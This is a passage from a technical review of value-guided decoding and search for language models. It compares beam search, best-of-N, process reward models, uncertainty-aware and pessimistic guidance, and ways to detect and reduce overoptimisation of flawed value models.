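In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on programming problems and running time both rose with the number of guidance steps, and they recommend four or eight steps. The full method solved 72.4% of 500 MATH problems, against 65.2% for best-of-N, and took about 40% longer on average across the benchmarks. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 38.4% and best-of-N scored 38.9%. Both the estimates and the final reward relied on agreement between sampled answers, so these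 results depend partly on how well agreement predicts correctness.

Linear bounds can be very pessimistic. In the three-letter example, each token's distribution is 0.0238 away from the target. Adding this up over 100 tokens gives a bound of 2.4, which is above the maximum possible distance of 1. The actual distance is 0.19.

### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks give the value model more text to evaluate. They also allow it to detect a mistake before a block is chosen, if the mistake and its visible consequence fall within the same block. But the base model has to write a good block by chance. In the three-letter example, it avoids c throughout an eight-token block only 3.9% of the time, so eight candidates include at least one good block in just 27% of cases. With single-token blocks, at least one of the eight is almost always good.

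Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate against the base model for the same KL divergence on their helpfulness and harmlessness task. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the efficiency gain over ordinary best-of-K would have disappeared.

A simple noise model can explain this result. Let each token change the true value by an independent random amount with variance s², so that the values of competing M-token blocks have variance s²M. Let each estimate have an independent error with variance σ². If everything is normally distributed, a selection that costs k nats of divergence can raise the average score by √(2k) standard deviations, and only the share s²M/(s²M + σ²) of the rise is real. Splitting a total divergence D evenly over the H/M blocks of a response gives a real gain of

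s√(2DH) × √(s²M/(s²M + σ²)).

If the estimates are exact, the second factor is 1 and block length makes no difference. When they are noisy, shorter blocks waste more of the divergence on selecting for errors in them.

The table applies this to a 128-token response with a divergence bound of about 10 nats, assuming the errors are as large as the true differences between 32-token blocks.

| Block length | Candidates per block | Tokens generated | Share of the gain with exact estimates |
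|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 60,000 | 7.7 million | 89% |
| 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 71% |
| 8 | 4 | 512 | 45% |

Longer blocks make better use of noisy estimates, but at a fixed divergence the number of candidates rises very steeply.

The bracket experiment seems to favor shorter blocks, but it fixed the number of candidates and did not penalize divergence from the base model. With best-of-8, accuracy was 97.5% for single tokens, 72.6% for blocks of four and 20.6% for blocks of 16. The base model rarely succeeded on this task, so the main difficulty was finding a good block, and the value model was trained for that one prompt. Single tokens also gave less variety, with 18 distinct correct completions compared with 104 for blocks of four. The divergence that Mudgal and colleagues report for blockwise decoding is an upper bound. It probably overstates the true figure most for short blocks, where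 several of the K candidates are often identical, so some of the disadvantage they found for short blocks may come from the measurement.

Block length matters even more for a decoder that erases text, because its number of moves grows with the square of the number of tokens or blocks it writes. Writing 500 tokens in 25 blocks of 20 would take about 625 moves, instead of 250,000 when writing one token at a time, although each move then requires sampling whole blocks as candidates.

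## Experiments on wider search with imperfect value models

If a search keeps more overrated prefixes as it compares more candidates, its advantage over plain sampling should shrink as the budget grows. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter base models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They guided a step-level beam search with either an outcome-trained value model or a process reward model, and compared it with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which a method produced at least one correct finished solution.

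On Level 5, the hardest category in MATH, search with outcome values led repeated sampling by 7.0 percentage points at one sample but trailed it by 23.9 at 32. Search can lead at one sample because it compares several candidate steps while producing that one solution. On Level 5 problems unlike those in the value model's training data, search trailed repeated sampling by 32.8 points.

### Lost paths and lost variety

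A search can fail because the base model never proposes a useful step or because the value model discards the useful ones. To separate these causes, Yu, Li and Wang had the base model complete the candidate prefixes and checked the answers. They counted a prefix as valid if a completion from it reached the right answer, and a failed search as a selection failure if valid prefixes were available but the search pruned them all. Selection failures made up 77–89% of failed searches.

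These hard labels can miss prefixes that rarely succeed, and a path labeled valid may still be a poor one. A completion can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Keeping a prefix with a 1% chance of success would rarely have led to a correct answer unless the later choices were much better, so the 77–89% figure is not the share of failures that a slightly better value model would fix.

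Pruning can also lose valid paths even when the scores are unbiased. If one of 128 candidates is valid and the search keeps 32 at random, it loses the valid one 75% of the time. Random pruning also makes the survivors more alike. Suppose the search extends each of 32 prefixes four times and keeps 32 of the 128 results at random. Two survivors picked at random have the same parent 2.4% of the time, and after ten such rounds they share an ancestor from those rounds 21% of the time. Pruning by value probably reduces the beam's diversity faster, because extensions of the same prefix tend to have similar scores.

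Coverage is very sensitive to how varied the paths are. If each independent sample has a 10% chance of solving any given problem, 32 samples solve 96.6% of problems. If search raises the chance for each path to 17%, but its 32 paths are so alike that they amount to seven independent attempts, they solve 72.9%, which is 23.7 points fewer. Reduced variety could therefore account for a deficit as large as the observed one, even though each path is more likely to succeed than a random sample. Real problems vary in difficulty, so this calculation does not show how much of the observed deficit came from reduced variety. A search with the same beam settings but random pruning would help to measure that.

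Beam search can lose the best response even when its values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a tree in which the best response begins with 0 and beam search ranks prefixes by the exact average of exp(reward/β). By the middle of the response, the search has dropped every prefix that begins with 0. For responses of 40 tokens, this happens at every beam width up to 2^19 (524,288).

### Beam search on easy and hard questions

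Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had earlier found a similar reversal when the system had to return one answer. They tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 generations. Their first scorer, trained on human step labels for GPT-4's solutions, was easy to exploit even with best-of-N sampling (the same as best-of-K on complete responses). They suspected the cause was a mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, so they trained a new process reward model on rollouts from their own base model. Its scores therefore estimate prefix values.

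With a budget of N, their step-level beam search keeps N/M of the N candidates in each round, for up to 40 rounds. They tried M = 4 and M = √N. To choose the final answer, the search adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and takes the answer with the highest total.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. The pattern depended on question difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the questions into five equal groups by the base model's success rate over 2,048 samples per question. Beam search got worse in the two easiest groups as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N in the next two groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest.

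The difference is arithmetically plausible. If 95% of candidates lead to a correct answer, choosing well can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, while repeatedly choosing overrated candidates can lower it far more. If only 10% do, even an unreliable scorer could improve accuracy. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy questions, where the scorer is already mostly right, further search amplifies spurious patterns in its scores.

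Snell and colleagues also found direct signs of exploitation in the text. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Their evidence from lookahead search is less clear. This method writes up to k further steps before scoring a candidate, which should make the score more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation, since lookahead search is the strongest optimiser of the three. But they also count k + 1 generations per path, so a budget of 256 generations with k = 3 allows only 64 paths, which could explain much of the gap.

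In some comparisons, choosing the search method by each question's difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-N with a quarter of the generations, such as 16 instead of 64. These counts exclude the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

### Later tests of process reward models

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) repeated the comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its associated process reward model. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, and the two versions of beam search averaged 71.8% and 71.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the beam searches generated considerably more tokens. Picking the best of 20 candidate steps instead of six did not help either, with accuracies of 71.2% and 71.6%.

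In the same experiment, 79.8% of problems had a correct solution among eight independent samples, so the scorer missed an available correct solution in about 7% of problems. The scores correlated with final correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that the scorer is less reliable for early steps.

However, the correlation would be somewhat lower for early prefixes even if their values were exact. When the reward R is 0 or 1 and V is its exact expected value, the correlation between them is the standard deviation of V divided by the standard deviation of R. Early in a solution, the values of different prefixes are closer together because the outcome is still open. If half of the prefixes have a value of 0.3 and half 0.7, the correlation is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, although no estimate is wrong. Comparing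 the scores with fresh rollouts would separate this effect from estimation error. The lower correlation on problem sets outside the scorer's training data is better evidence of unreliability, though differences in difficulty could also contribute.

Whether search helps a given base model can depend on the scorer. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, search improved markedly with larger budgets under two families of process reward model, Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math, but did worse than majority voting under two others, Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow. Across Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, search did better than best-of-N for the small models and worse for the large ones. This fits the result on easy questions, since the same problems are easier for a stronger base model. Zhang and colleagues found a slight advantage for search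 with a 7-billion-parameter base model when a 72-billion-parameter process reward model chose among eight steps at a time.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse when the top score belongs to a prefix that can no longer reach the right answer. Suppose two of 16 candidates are viable, all scores have independent normal noise, and no viable candidate's expected score is more than one standard deviation above that of a non-viable one. Their argument then runs as follows:

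1. Both viable candidates have noise below 0.4 standard deviations with probability 0.655² = 0.43.
2. At least one of the 14 others has noise above 1.4 standard deviations with probability 1 − 0.919^14 = 0.69.
3. If both events occur, a non-viable candidate wins. The search therefore picks one at least 30% of the time.

Picking at random would give a non-viable candidate 88% of the time, so this result, like the proposed limit on beam width, does not show that selection does harm. Viability also has the same weakness as the best-continuation value, because almost any prefix of a long response may count as viable.

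Their experiments tested variety more practically. They used the same scorer, but instead of keeping only the highest-scored prefixes, they balanced high scores against similarity between the kept prefixes. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average. Ordinary search therefore probably loses some performance by keeping prefixes that are too alike, although the new rule also reduces the influence of extreme scores, which may explain some of the gain.

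### Value-Guided Search

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained steady gains from wider search on competition mathematics. Their base models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of reasoning that have no natural division into steps, so the search proceeds in blocks of 4,096 tokens.

They collected the training data for the value model in four stages:

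1. For each of about 50,000 problems, models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote 14 partial responses in total.
2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed each one from four random points, giving 56 completions per problem.
3. A program labelled every completion correct, incorrect or unfinished.
4. The researchers removed problems on which all 56 completions failed, leaving 2.5 million labelled responses with over 30 billion tokens.

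A 1.5-billion-parameter value model then learned to predict the label from every position in the completion. Its predicted probability of "correct" is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix value under the small model. Drawing the partial responses from several models exposes the value model to more varied prefixes than the small model would write alone. Removing the problems that were never solved excludes unanswerable questions but also the hardest ones, which may make the value model overestimate the chance of success on problems the small model cannot solve.

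The search extends each surviving prefix with two blocks and keeps half of the resulting candidates. It chooses the final answer by a weighted majority vote, in which each solution adds its estimated value to the total for its answer, rather than returning the solution with the highest value. For larger budgets, the system runs several independent searches and pools their solutions in one vote.

The next table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from four competitions, with the smallest base model and a budget of 256 generations. A plain majority vote scored 39.7%.

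| Scoring model | Weighted vote over independent samples | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The value model gains six points over the plain vote, 3.5 from weighting the votes and 2.5 from the search. The two older process reward models added almost nothing in either role. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long chains of reasoning, which differ from the solutions those models trained on.

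They also ran the control that would help to interpret Yu, Li and Wang's results. They kept the search settings and the final vote the same but chose between blocks at random, and accuracy was lower at every budget they tested. A mixture of guided and random searches had accuracy roughly in between. The value model's choices during the search therefore helped, beyond its contribution to the vote. But search brought no such benefit when the system returned the single highest-scored solution.

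The gain was smaller when the value model guided a base model much stronger than the one used to produce its training labels. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, guided search scored 56.4% against 50.5% for majority voting, and with a 14-billion-parameter model it scored 61.0% against 59.6%. The smaller model had a budget of 128 generations and the larger one 64, so the two gains are not entirely comparable. On the 2025 AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with guided search, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%, a difference of about two problems out of 30.

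### Earlier successes with tokens and short texts

Guided search had worked in less demanding settings before researchers applied it to long reasoning. In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) varied the quality of the value model. For translation, they scored text by mixing its similarity to the correct translation with its similarity to an unrelated sentence, and changed the mix in stages from a perfect score to a useless one. For avoiding toxic text, they used checkpoints saved at successive points in a classifier's training.

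Their beam search ranked tokens by a weighted combination of the language model's probability and the estimated value. It improved quickly once the values carried some information. Even with random values, it was never worse than ordinary beam search, because the researchers tuned the settings before each test on a small set of examples with known quality, and this tuning could set the weight on useless values close to zero. The result supports tuning the strength of guidance against the true reward, but it does not show that a decoder with fixed settings is robust to a bad value model.

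Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used the value network that PPO training produces and developers usually discard. Their method, PPO-MCTS, applies Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, to every token. It runs 50 simulations before writing one:

1. Starting from the current text, follow tokens with high estimated values, with a bonus for tokens that the language model considers likely and the search has seldom visited.
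2. At the first unexplored prefix, list its most probable next tokens and estimate the prefix's value.
3. Update the average value of every prefix on the path back to the current text.

The decoder then chooses the next token based on how often the simulations visited it. An overrated prefix gets more visits at first, but its average value also includes the estimates for its extensions, which can lower it. This only helps if the errors do not persist in the extensions.

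On prompts with negative sentiment, the share of continuations with positive sentiment rose from 52% to 87%. On prompts with positive sentiment, the share with negative sentiment rose from 65% to 91%. Maximum toxicity, averaged over another set of prompts, fell by 34%. Gains on a question-answering task and for a chatbot were much smaller. The value model had trained on text from the same language model that proposed the tokens, which limited the distribution shift.

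The results depended on the search as well as the values. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues tried dropping the tree and choosing from a shortlist of likely tokens by value alone. The average reward was 0.89, compared with 1.72 with no guidance and 1.75 with the full method. This simpler rule also ignored how probable each shortlisted token was, so little kept its output close to normal text.

Larger searches achieved the target sentiment more often but made the text less fluent. When the target was negative sentiment, people judged the unguided text more fluent in 44% of comparisons and the guided text more fluent in 34%, although the guided text had slightly better perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency.

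### Optimising solutions against a fixed scorer

A search with a base model can only find the scorer's errors on text that the base model proposes. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for these errors more directly by editing correct solutions to GSM8K problems. Their program made the final answer wrong, varied the kind and amount of other changes, and kept the edits that most increased the scorer's rating.

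When solutions were scored by the average of a Qwen process reward model's step scores, the program found a wrong solution that outscored the correct original on about 17% of problems. Most of the increases were modest, but on 3.7% of problems the increase exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increases came from padding. In a control experiment, adding harmless lines without any deceptive argument also raised scores.

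The effect comes from averaging the step scores. If four steps score 0.9 and a wrong last step scores 0.1, the average is 0.74. Adding five lines of filler that each score 0.95 raises it to 0.845. The minimum score stays at 0.1 however much filler follows. Using the minimum left only one successful edit on GSM8K. On harder problems it left 19, but the largest increase was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the average.

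The vulnerability also depended on the model. A second process reward model, based on Llama, often gave a wrong solution the higher score, but by at most 0.005. All these results come from a few chosen types of edits, made by a program that knew the correct answer. They show that a scorer can reward padding, but not how often guided decoding would produce it.

Using only the latest step's score doesn't protect as well as taking the minimum, because an earlier low score no longer counts unless the mistake also lowers the later step's score. But Snell and colleagues and Cinquin and colleagues both got their best accuracy from the last score when choosing among complete solutions, so resisting padding and scoring ordinary text accurately may require different rules.

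### Why the results differ

Variety improves coverage much more than it improves the accuracy of a single final answer. Coverage is the relevant measure for a programming task with reliable tests, because the tests can pick out a single correct solution. A chatbot has to return one response, so a correct solution among its candidates doesn't help if the scorer doesn't select it.

The choice of measure also helps to explain why Yu, Li and Wang found large deficits on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that search helped most on fairly hard ones. On hard problems, independent attempts keep adding to coverage, so repeated sampling gains a lot from a larger budget. Guidance can still help turn coverage into one correct answer by making correct solutions less rare. The two studies also defined difficulty differently, since MATH's levels are fixed labels and Snell and colleagues' difficulty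 groups depend on the base model.

"Width" means different things in different papers. In Value-Guided Search, a width of two means two continuations per prefix, so with a budget of 256 the search keeps 128 prefixes. In Dalal and colleagues' beam search, where the useful width depended on the scorer, a width of four means four surviving prefixes with four continuations each. The share of candidates that survives each round and the number of rounds are better guides than width to how strongly a search selects for high scores.

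If each surviving prefix has M continuations and the number of survivors stays constant, a random survivor after H rounds has a density ratio of at most M^H. Value-Guided Search produced responses averaging 11,219 tokens, or about three blocks, so its bound is roughly 2³ = 8. Ten rounds with M = 4 allow a ratio of 4^10, or about a million. The low bound probably contributed to the success of Value-Guided Search, along with the other advantages of long blocks. Its accuracy fell when the blocks were shorter.

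The method of choosing the final answer can undo or preserve the gains from wider search. Suppose four solutions reach the correct answer with scores of 0.6 each, and one wrong solution scores 0.99. Picking the highest score returns the wrong answer, while the weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns the correct one, 2.4 to 0.99. The vote helps less if many solutions descend from the same overrated prefix and repeat its mistake, which is a reason to pool independent searches. It also requires answers that a program can match, so it can't be applied directly to essays or open-ended conversations.

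### Signs of exploitation in logs

Developers rarely know the true value of every prefix, but they can find signs of exploitation in logs of the kept candidates and their scores. None of the signs below is conclusive.

| Sign | How exploitation could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value rises while fresh-rollout success falls | The decoder keeps overrated prefixes | Finished responses leave the average; rollouts have different settings; the decoder uses soft values |
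| Estimated value rises while success stays level | Errors decide which candidates survive | The optimizer's curse among equally good candidates; too few rollouts to detect a gain |
| Repeated filler | Filler scores better than useful steps | The base model loops by itself; the solution is already complete |
| Premature endings | A finished wrong solution outscores better unfinished ones | The problem is easy; shorter solutions avoid the token limit |
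| Most survivors share an early prefix | One overrated prefix fills the beam | That prefix is better; random pruning has reduced variety |
| The system returns a wrong answer although it found a correct one | The scorer overrates the wrong solution | The answer-matching program treats equivalent answers as different |

The first sign, a fall in the average prefix value from block to block, is the strongest. When the base model writes without guidance, the average over many responses stays the same, because each prefix's value is the average of the values of its extensions. Random pruning does not change this average either. A clear fall under guidance therefore means that the choices favour prefixes from which the base model does worse.

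Finished responses have to stay in the calculation, with their final rewards. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate and four-block solutions, and the other half are hard, with a 30% success rate and longer solutions. Dropping finished responses would make average success fall from 60% to 30% at the fifth block, even without any exploitation. The rollouts also need the same sampling temperature and total token limit as the original response.

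Even a real fall can be by design if the decoder uses soft values, because these can favour prefixes like B in the first section. Guided completions of the same prefixes distinguish this effect from exploitation.

Judging whether a search ends responses too early requires checking the final reward. A finished solution that looks right may score 0.95, while a sound but unfinished one scores 0.7 because its outcome is still uncertain. The search will favour the finished one, which is sensible if the scores are accurate. In Value-Guided Search, responses were 12% shorter than the base model's, and accuracy rose. Up to half of the base model's responses hit the token limit before finishing, and the value model had learned to score such responses as failures.

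The most useful control for testing whether guidance causes filler and loss of variety is a search that uses the same prompts and the same number of candidates and survivors, but picks the survivors at random. If filler is just as common in the random search, it comes from the base model. If survivors share an early prefix much more often under guidance, rollouts from that prefix and from the discarded alternatives can show whether the shared prefix leads to better text.

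## Reducing exploitation by retraining, uncertainty estimates and weaker guidance

If guidance favours overrated prefixes, a developer can retrain the value model to correct errors that show up in guided text. Uncertainty estimates help the developer decide which scores to trust when prefixes are unlike the training data. Weaker guidance limits the damage from any kind of error but gives up some of the benefit of accurate estimates.

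### Retraining on guided text

A value model trained only on base-model text gets few corrections on the prefixes that guidance makes common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with a loop called Iterative Value Refinement:

1. Sample four responses to each training prompt from the base model and score them with a reward model.
2. Train the value model to predict the final reward from every prefix.
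3. Guide the base model with the new value model, sample four more responses per prompt, and score them.
4. Train the value model on these responses, and repeat from step 3.

On multi-turn dialogue, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 guided by blockwise beam search earned an average reward of 2.82 when the value function was trained on text from the base model. Retraining the value function on guided text raised the reward to about 3.1 after one round and 3.15 after another. On summarisation, retraining on guided text raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3, while the unguided base model scored 3.2.

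The reward model that labelled the training data seems to have scored these tests too, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its errors more effectively. Retraining cannot correct those errors, because the labels contain them. In a separate check, GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue responses to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons. For value models trained only on base-model text, the figures were 64.9% with Monte Carlo targets and 68.5% with TD(λ). Liu and colleagues do not report this measure for each round. Their method used eight times as much training compute as these simpler value models, and half as much as direct preference optimisation, which retrains the language model itself.

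Retraining on guided text also changes what the value model estimates, because the labels now measure how well the guided decoder finishes a response. In the first section's example, a decoder with exact prefix values and λ = 10 averaged 0.63, because it usually chose prefix A over prefix B, whose values under the base model were 0.5 and 0.4. The decoder's own responses from B almost always succeed, so a value model trained on them would put B near 1. The next decoder would choose B 99% of the time and average 0.997.

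These labels are correct only for the strength of guidance that produced them. If the developer later weakens the guidance, B will succeed less often than its label predicts. The developer can avoid this dependence by cutting guided responses at random points and having the base model finish them. This requires generating extra completions, but the labels then estimate the ordinary prefix value in every round, so the developer can pool data from all rounds.

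Each round of retraining can correct old errors and expose new ones. Suppose one in five of the base model's blocks repeats earlier text and one in 100 contains a subtle mistake. Both lead to failure, but the value model scores repetition highest, subtle mistakes next and sound blocks lowest. With 16 candidates, the decoder keeps a repetitive block 97% of the time and a subtle mistake only 0.5% of the time, less often than the base model writes one. After retraining corrects the scores for repetition, the decoder keeps a subtle mistake 15% of the time.

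The overall failure rate still falls from 98% to 15%, and there are plenty of subtle mistakes to train on in the next round. At a single decision, the process should stabilize, because blocks much rarer than one in K seldom appear among K candidates. Over a long response, however, correcting an early choice leads the decoder to prefixes it had not reached before. The training data should also keep examples from earlier rounds, because a decoder that has stopped writing repetitive text no longer supplies examples of it, and the value model may stop giving such text low values.

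### Value models that estimate their own uncertainty

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, tackle the scaling flaws that they had found in guided search. Their value model produces a range of estimates for each prefix:

value = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ.

Here x is the network's internal representation of the prefix, x·b is the ordinary estimate, and ζ is a random vector of ten numbers. W₀ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts W so that it cancels W₀ on prefixes like those in the training data, where the estimate then barely changes with ζ. The cancellation is incomplete on unfamiliar prefixes, so their estimates vary more with ζ. This adds little computation, because the large network computes x only once, however many values of ζ the search tries.

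To choose b of the candidates, the search uses a procedure called Group Thompson Sampling:

1. Draw one ζ and use it to estimate the value of every candidate.
2. Keep the candidate with the highest estimate.
3. Repeat with new draws until there are b different candidates. If too many draws pick a candidate the search already has, choose a new one at random.

The table shows coverage on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

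| Solutions per problem | Unguided sampling | Ordinary guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the new search recovered almost all the coverage that ordinary guidance had lost, but it did not beat unguided sampling. With one solution, it was 7.6 points worse than ordinary guided search. It was also ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where Yu and colleagues consider the value model too inaccurate for uncertainty estimates to help.

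Some of the improvement may come from variety, because random draws keep a more mixed set of candidates than a fixed ranking does. The experiments include no control that adds the same amount of noise to every candidate regardless of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tested a fixed ranking by each candidate's probability of being the best, and it gave lower coverage than the random draws.

### Ensembles and lower-confidence scores

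A developer can also train several value models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A lower-confidence score is the average estimate minus c times the standard deviation across models, where c sets the degree of caution. Conservative Q-learning instead trains the value model itself to give cautious estimates.

Suppose five value models score two prefixes. The first resembles much of the training data, and its estimates are 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The second is unusual, and its estimates are 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.224.

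| Rule | Familiar prefix | Unusual prefix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.61 | 0.70 | Unusual |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.48 | Familiar |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.92 | Unusual |
| One model picked at random | varies | varies | Unusual 60% of the time |

Any c above 0.43 favours the familiar prefix. That caution makes sense for a chatbot that has to return one response, though it will also reject some good but unusual text. A search whose solutions will be checked reliably can keep both prefixes, since one success is enough. Even in such a search, rewarding uncertainty too much can reduce coverage. When Yu and colleagues ranked candidates by the average plus one standard deviation, coverage was lower than when they ignored uncertainty.

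Disagreement gives no warning of a mistake that all the models share. If every model has learned that confident-sounding solutions succeed, they may all score a confident wrong one at about 0.9, and the penalty almost vanishes. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five models reduces the error only to

0.1 × √(0.8 + 0.2/5) = 0.092,

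while their typical disagreement is 0.1 × √0.2 = 0.045, about half the actual error. Starting from different language models and training on different responses should lower the correlation, but running five full networks costs five times as much as running one. The cheaper method of Yu and colleagues shares x across all its estimates. If the network represents a padded solution in the same way as a good one, no choice of ζ can tell them apart.

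### Choosing a smaller λ or K

Weakening the guidance doesn't require knowing where the errors are. In the earlier example with tokens X, Y and Z, the value model scores Z at 0.9 although its true value is 0.1. The average true value is 0.280 without guidance, 0.284 at λ = 1, 0.280 at λ = 2 and 0.12 at λ = 10. If the estimate for Z were correct, lowering λ from 10 to 2 would reduce the average from 0.88 to 0.49. The right strength therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are.

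When the decoder chooses a single token, the average true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between true and estimated values under the guided distribution. Increasing λ therefore helps as long as, among the tokens the decoder writes at the current λ, those with higher estimates tend to be better. In the example, the covariance reaches zero at about λ = 1.

Khalaf and colleagues use the same principle to tune the selection of complete responses. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both a score and a true reward. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the strength at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-K, this means solving

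∫ r(u) × (1 + K ln u) × u^(K−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is again the average true reward at percentile u. They also study soft best-of-K, which picks among K samples with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the top one. In a synthetic test, they reversed the relation between score and true reward for the top 5% of responses. From about 50 samples onwards, soft selection with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-K.

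They also trained small reward models on preference labels and used a larger reward model as the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. When the true reward rose and then fell as guidance got stronger, tuning the guidance strength found the peak. When the scores were misleading throughout, the best setting was no guidance.

The calibration also works for a single choice between blocks if r(u) is redefined as the average reward when the base model completes the response from a block at percentile u. It does not apply directly to a long response, because stronger guidance at early blocks changes which prefixes the later blocks extend, and r(u) may differ for those prefixes. The developer would have to collect new true rewards at each guidance strength, and it would then be simpler to compare the strengths directly.

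### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues limit the influence of extreme scores by changing the penalty for leaving the base model. Let C be the average density ratio over guided text, rather than the largest. Then

average absolute error on guided text ≤ √(C × mean squared error on base-model text).

Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty of β × (C − 1)/2, known as a chi-squared penalty. The solution gives each response y the probability

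π(y) = p(y) × max(0, (score(y) − ν)/β),

where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it cannot exceed 11, while the KL penalty allows ratios of up to 22,026. In practice, the method samples N responses to estimate ν and then accepts one at random, with a probability that rises with its score. Since β sets the strength separately, a larger N does not force stronger selection, as it does in best-of-N.

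When applied to complete responses in the one-in-100 example, the method returns a failure 6% of the time at β = 0.1, with an average true reward of 0.50. A KL penalty tuned to give the same average score returns a failure 9.7% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.47. Best-of-4 does better than both, with 3.9% failures and an average true reward of 0.54. It uses only the ranking, so a score far above the rest gets no extra weight, and choosing a small K is therefore already a simple form of pessimism.

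Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic method with best-of-N sampling (N = 8,192) on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model. With OASST, the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic method by 12.0% and 12.4%. These results use the best β for each case, so they apply only if the developer can tune it.

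The error inequality holds for prefixes as well as responses. But for ten blocks of best-of-4, C is about 3,900, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on base-model text guarantees only that the average error on guided text is below 0.62. Applying the chi-squared rule separately at each block does not solve this, because each block's ratio can be as high as 11, and the product over ten blocks can reach 26 billion.

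A developer could instead apply the penalty to the whole response. The weight max(0, (score − ν)/β) depends only on the finished text, so a value model could learn its average over base-model completions, just as it learns W for soft values. If these averages were exact, multiplying the base model's token probabilities by them would produce samples from the pessimistic distribution. The method needs an estimate of ν for each prompt, and errors in the learned averages would accumulate over tokens as before. Huang and colleagues' guarantee is for a procedure that scores complete responses, so it would not apply to this decoder.

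### Guiding only some tokens

Guiding fewer tokens shortens the horizon without weakening the guidance on those tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guides a token only when the base model is uncertain about it. At each position, the decoder computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p(z) log p(z), and uses the value model only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

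Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, but the value model mistakenly scores the wrong one 0.5 higher. At λ = 10, guidance raises the wrong token's probability to 60%. The base model's entropy is only 0.06, so the sparse decoder would leave the choice to the base model.

Across Qwen3 and Llama models, the best results usually came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, with a threshold of about 1.0. Guiding about 20% generally matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. Using entropy to choose which tokens to guide worked better than choosing them at random. Raising the guidance strength sometimes lowered quality when the decoder guided every token, but guiding fewer tokens allowed higher strengths.

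It is uncertain how much of this applies to an accurate value model. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on existing datasets instead of the base model's own responses, and required only that the average of its estimates over a response match the final reward. This training objective barely constrains the estimate for any one prefix, so skipping many estimates may help more than it would with well-trained prefix values. The reward model that judged the responses came from the same family as the one that supplied the training labels, although evaluations by GPT-4o showed similar trends in some settings.

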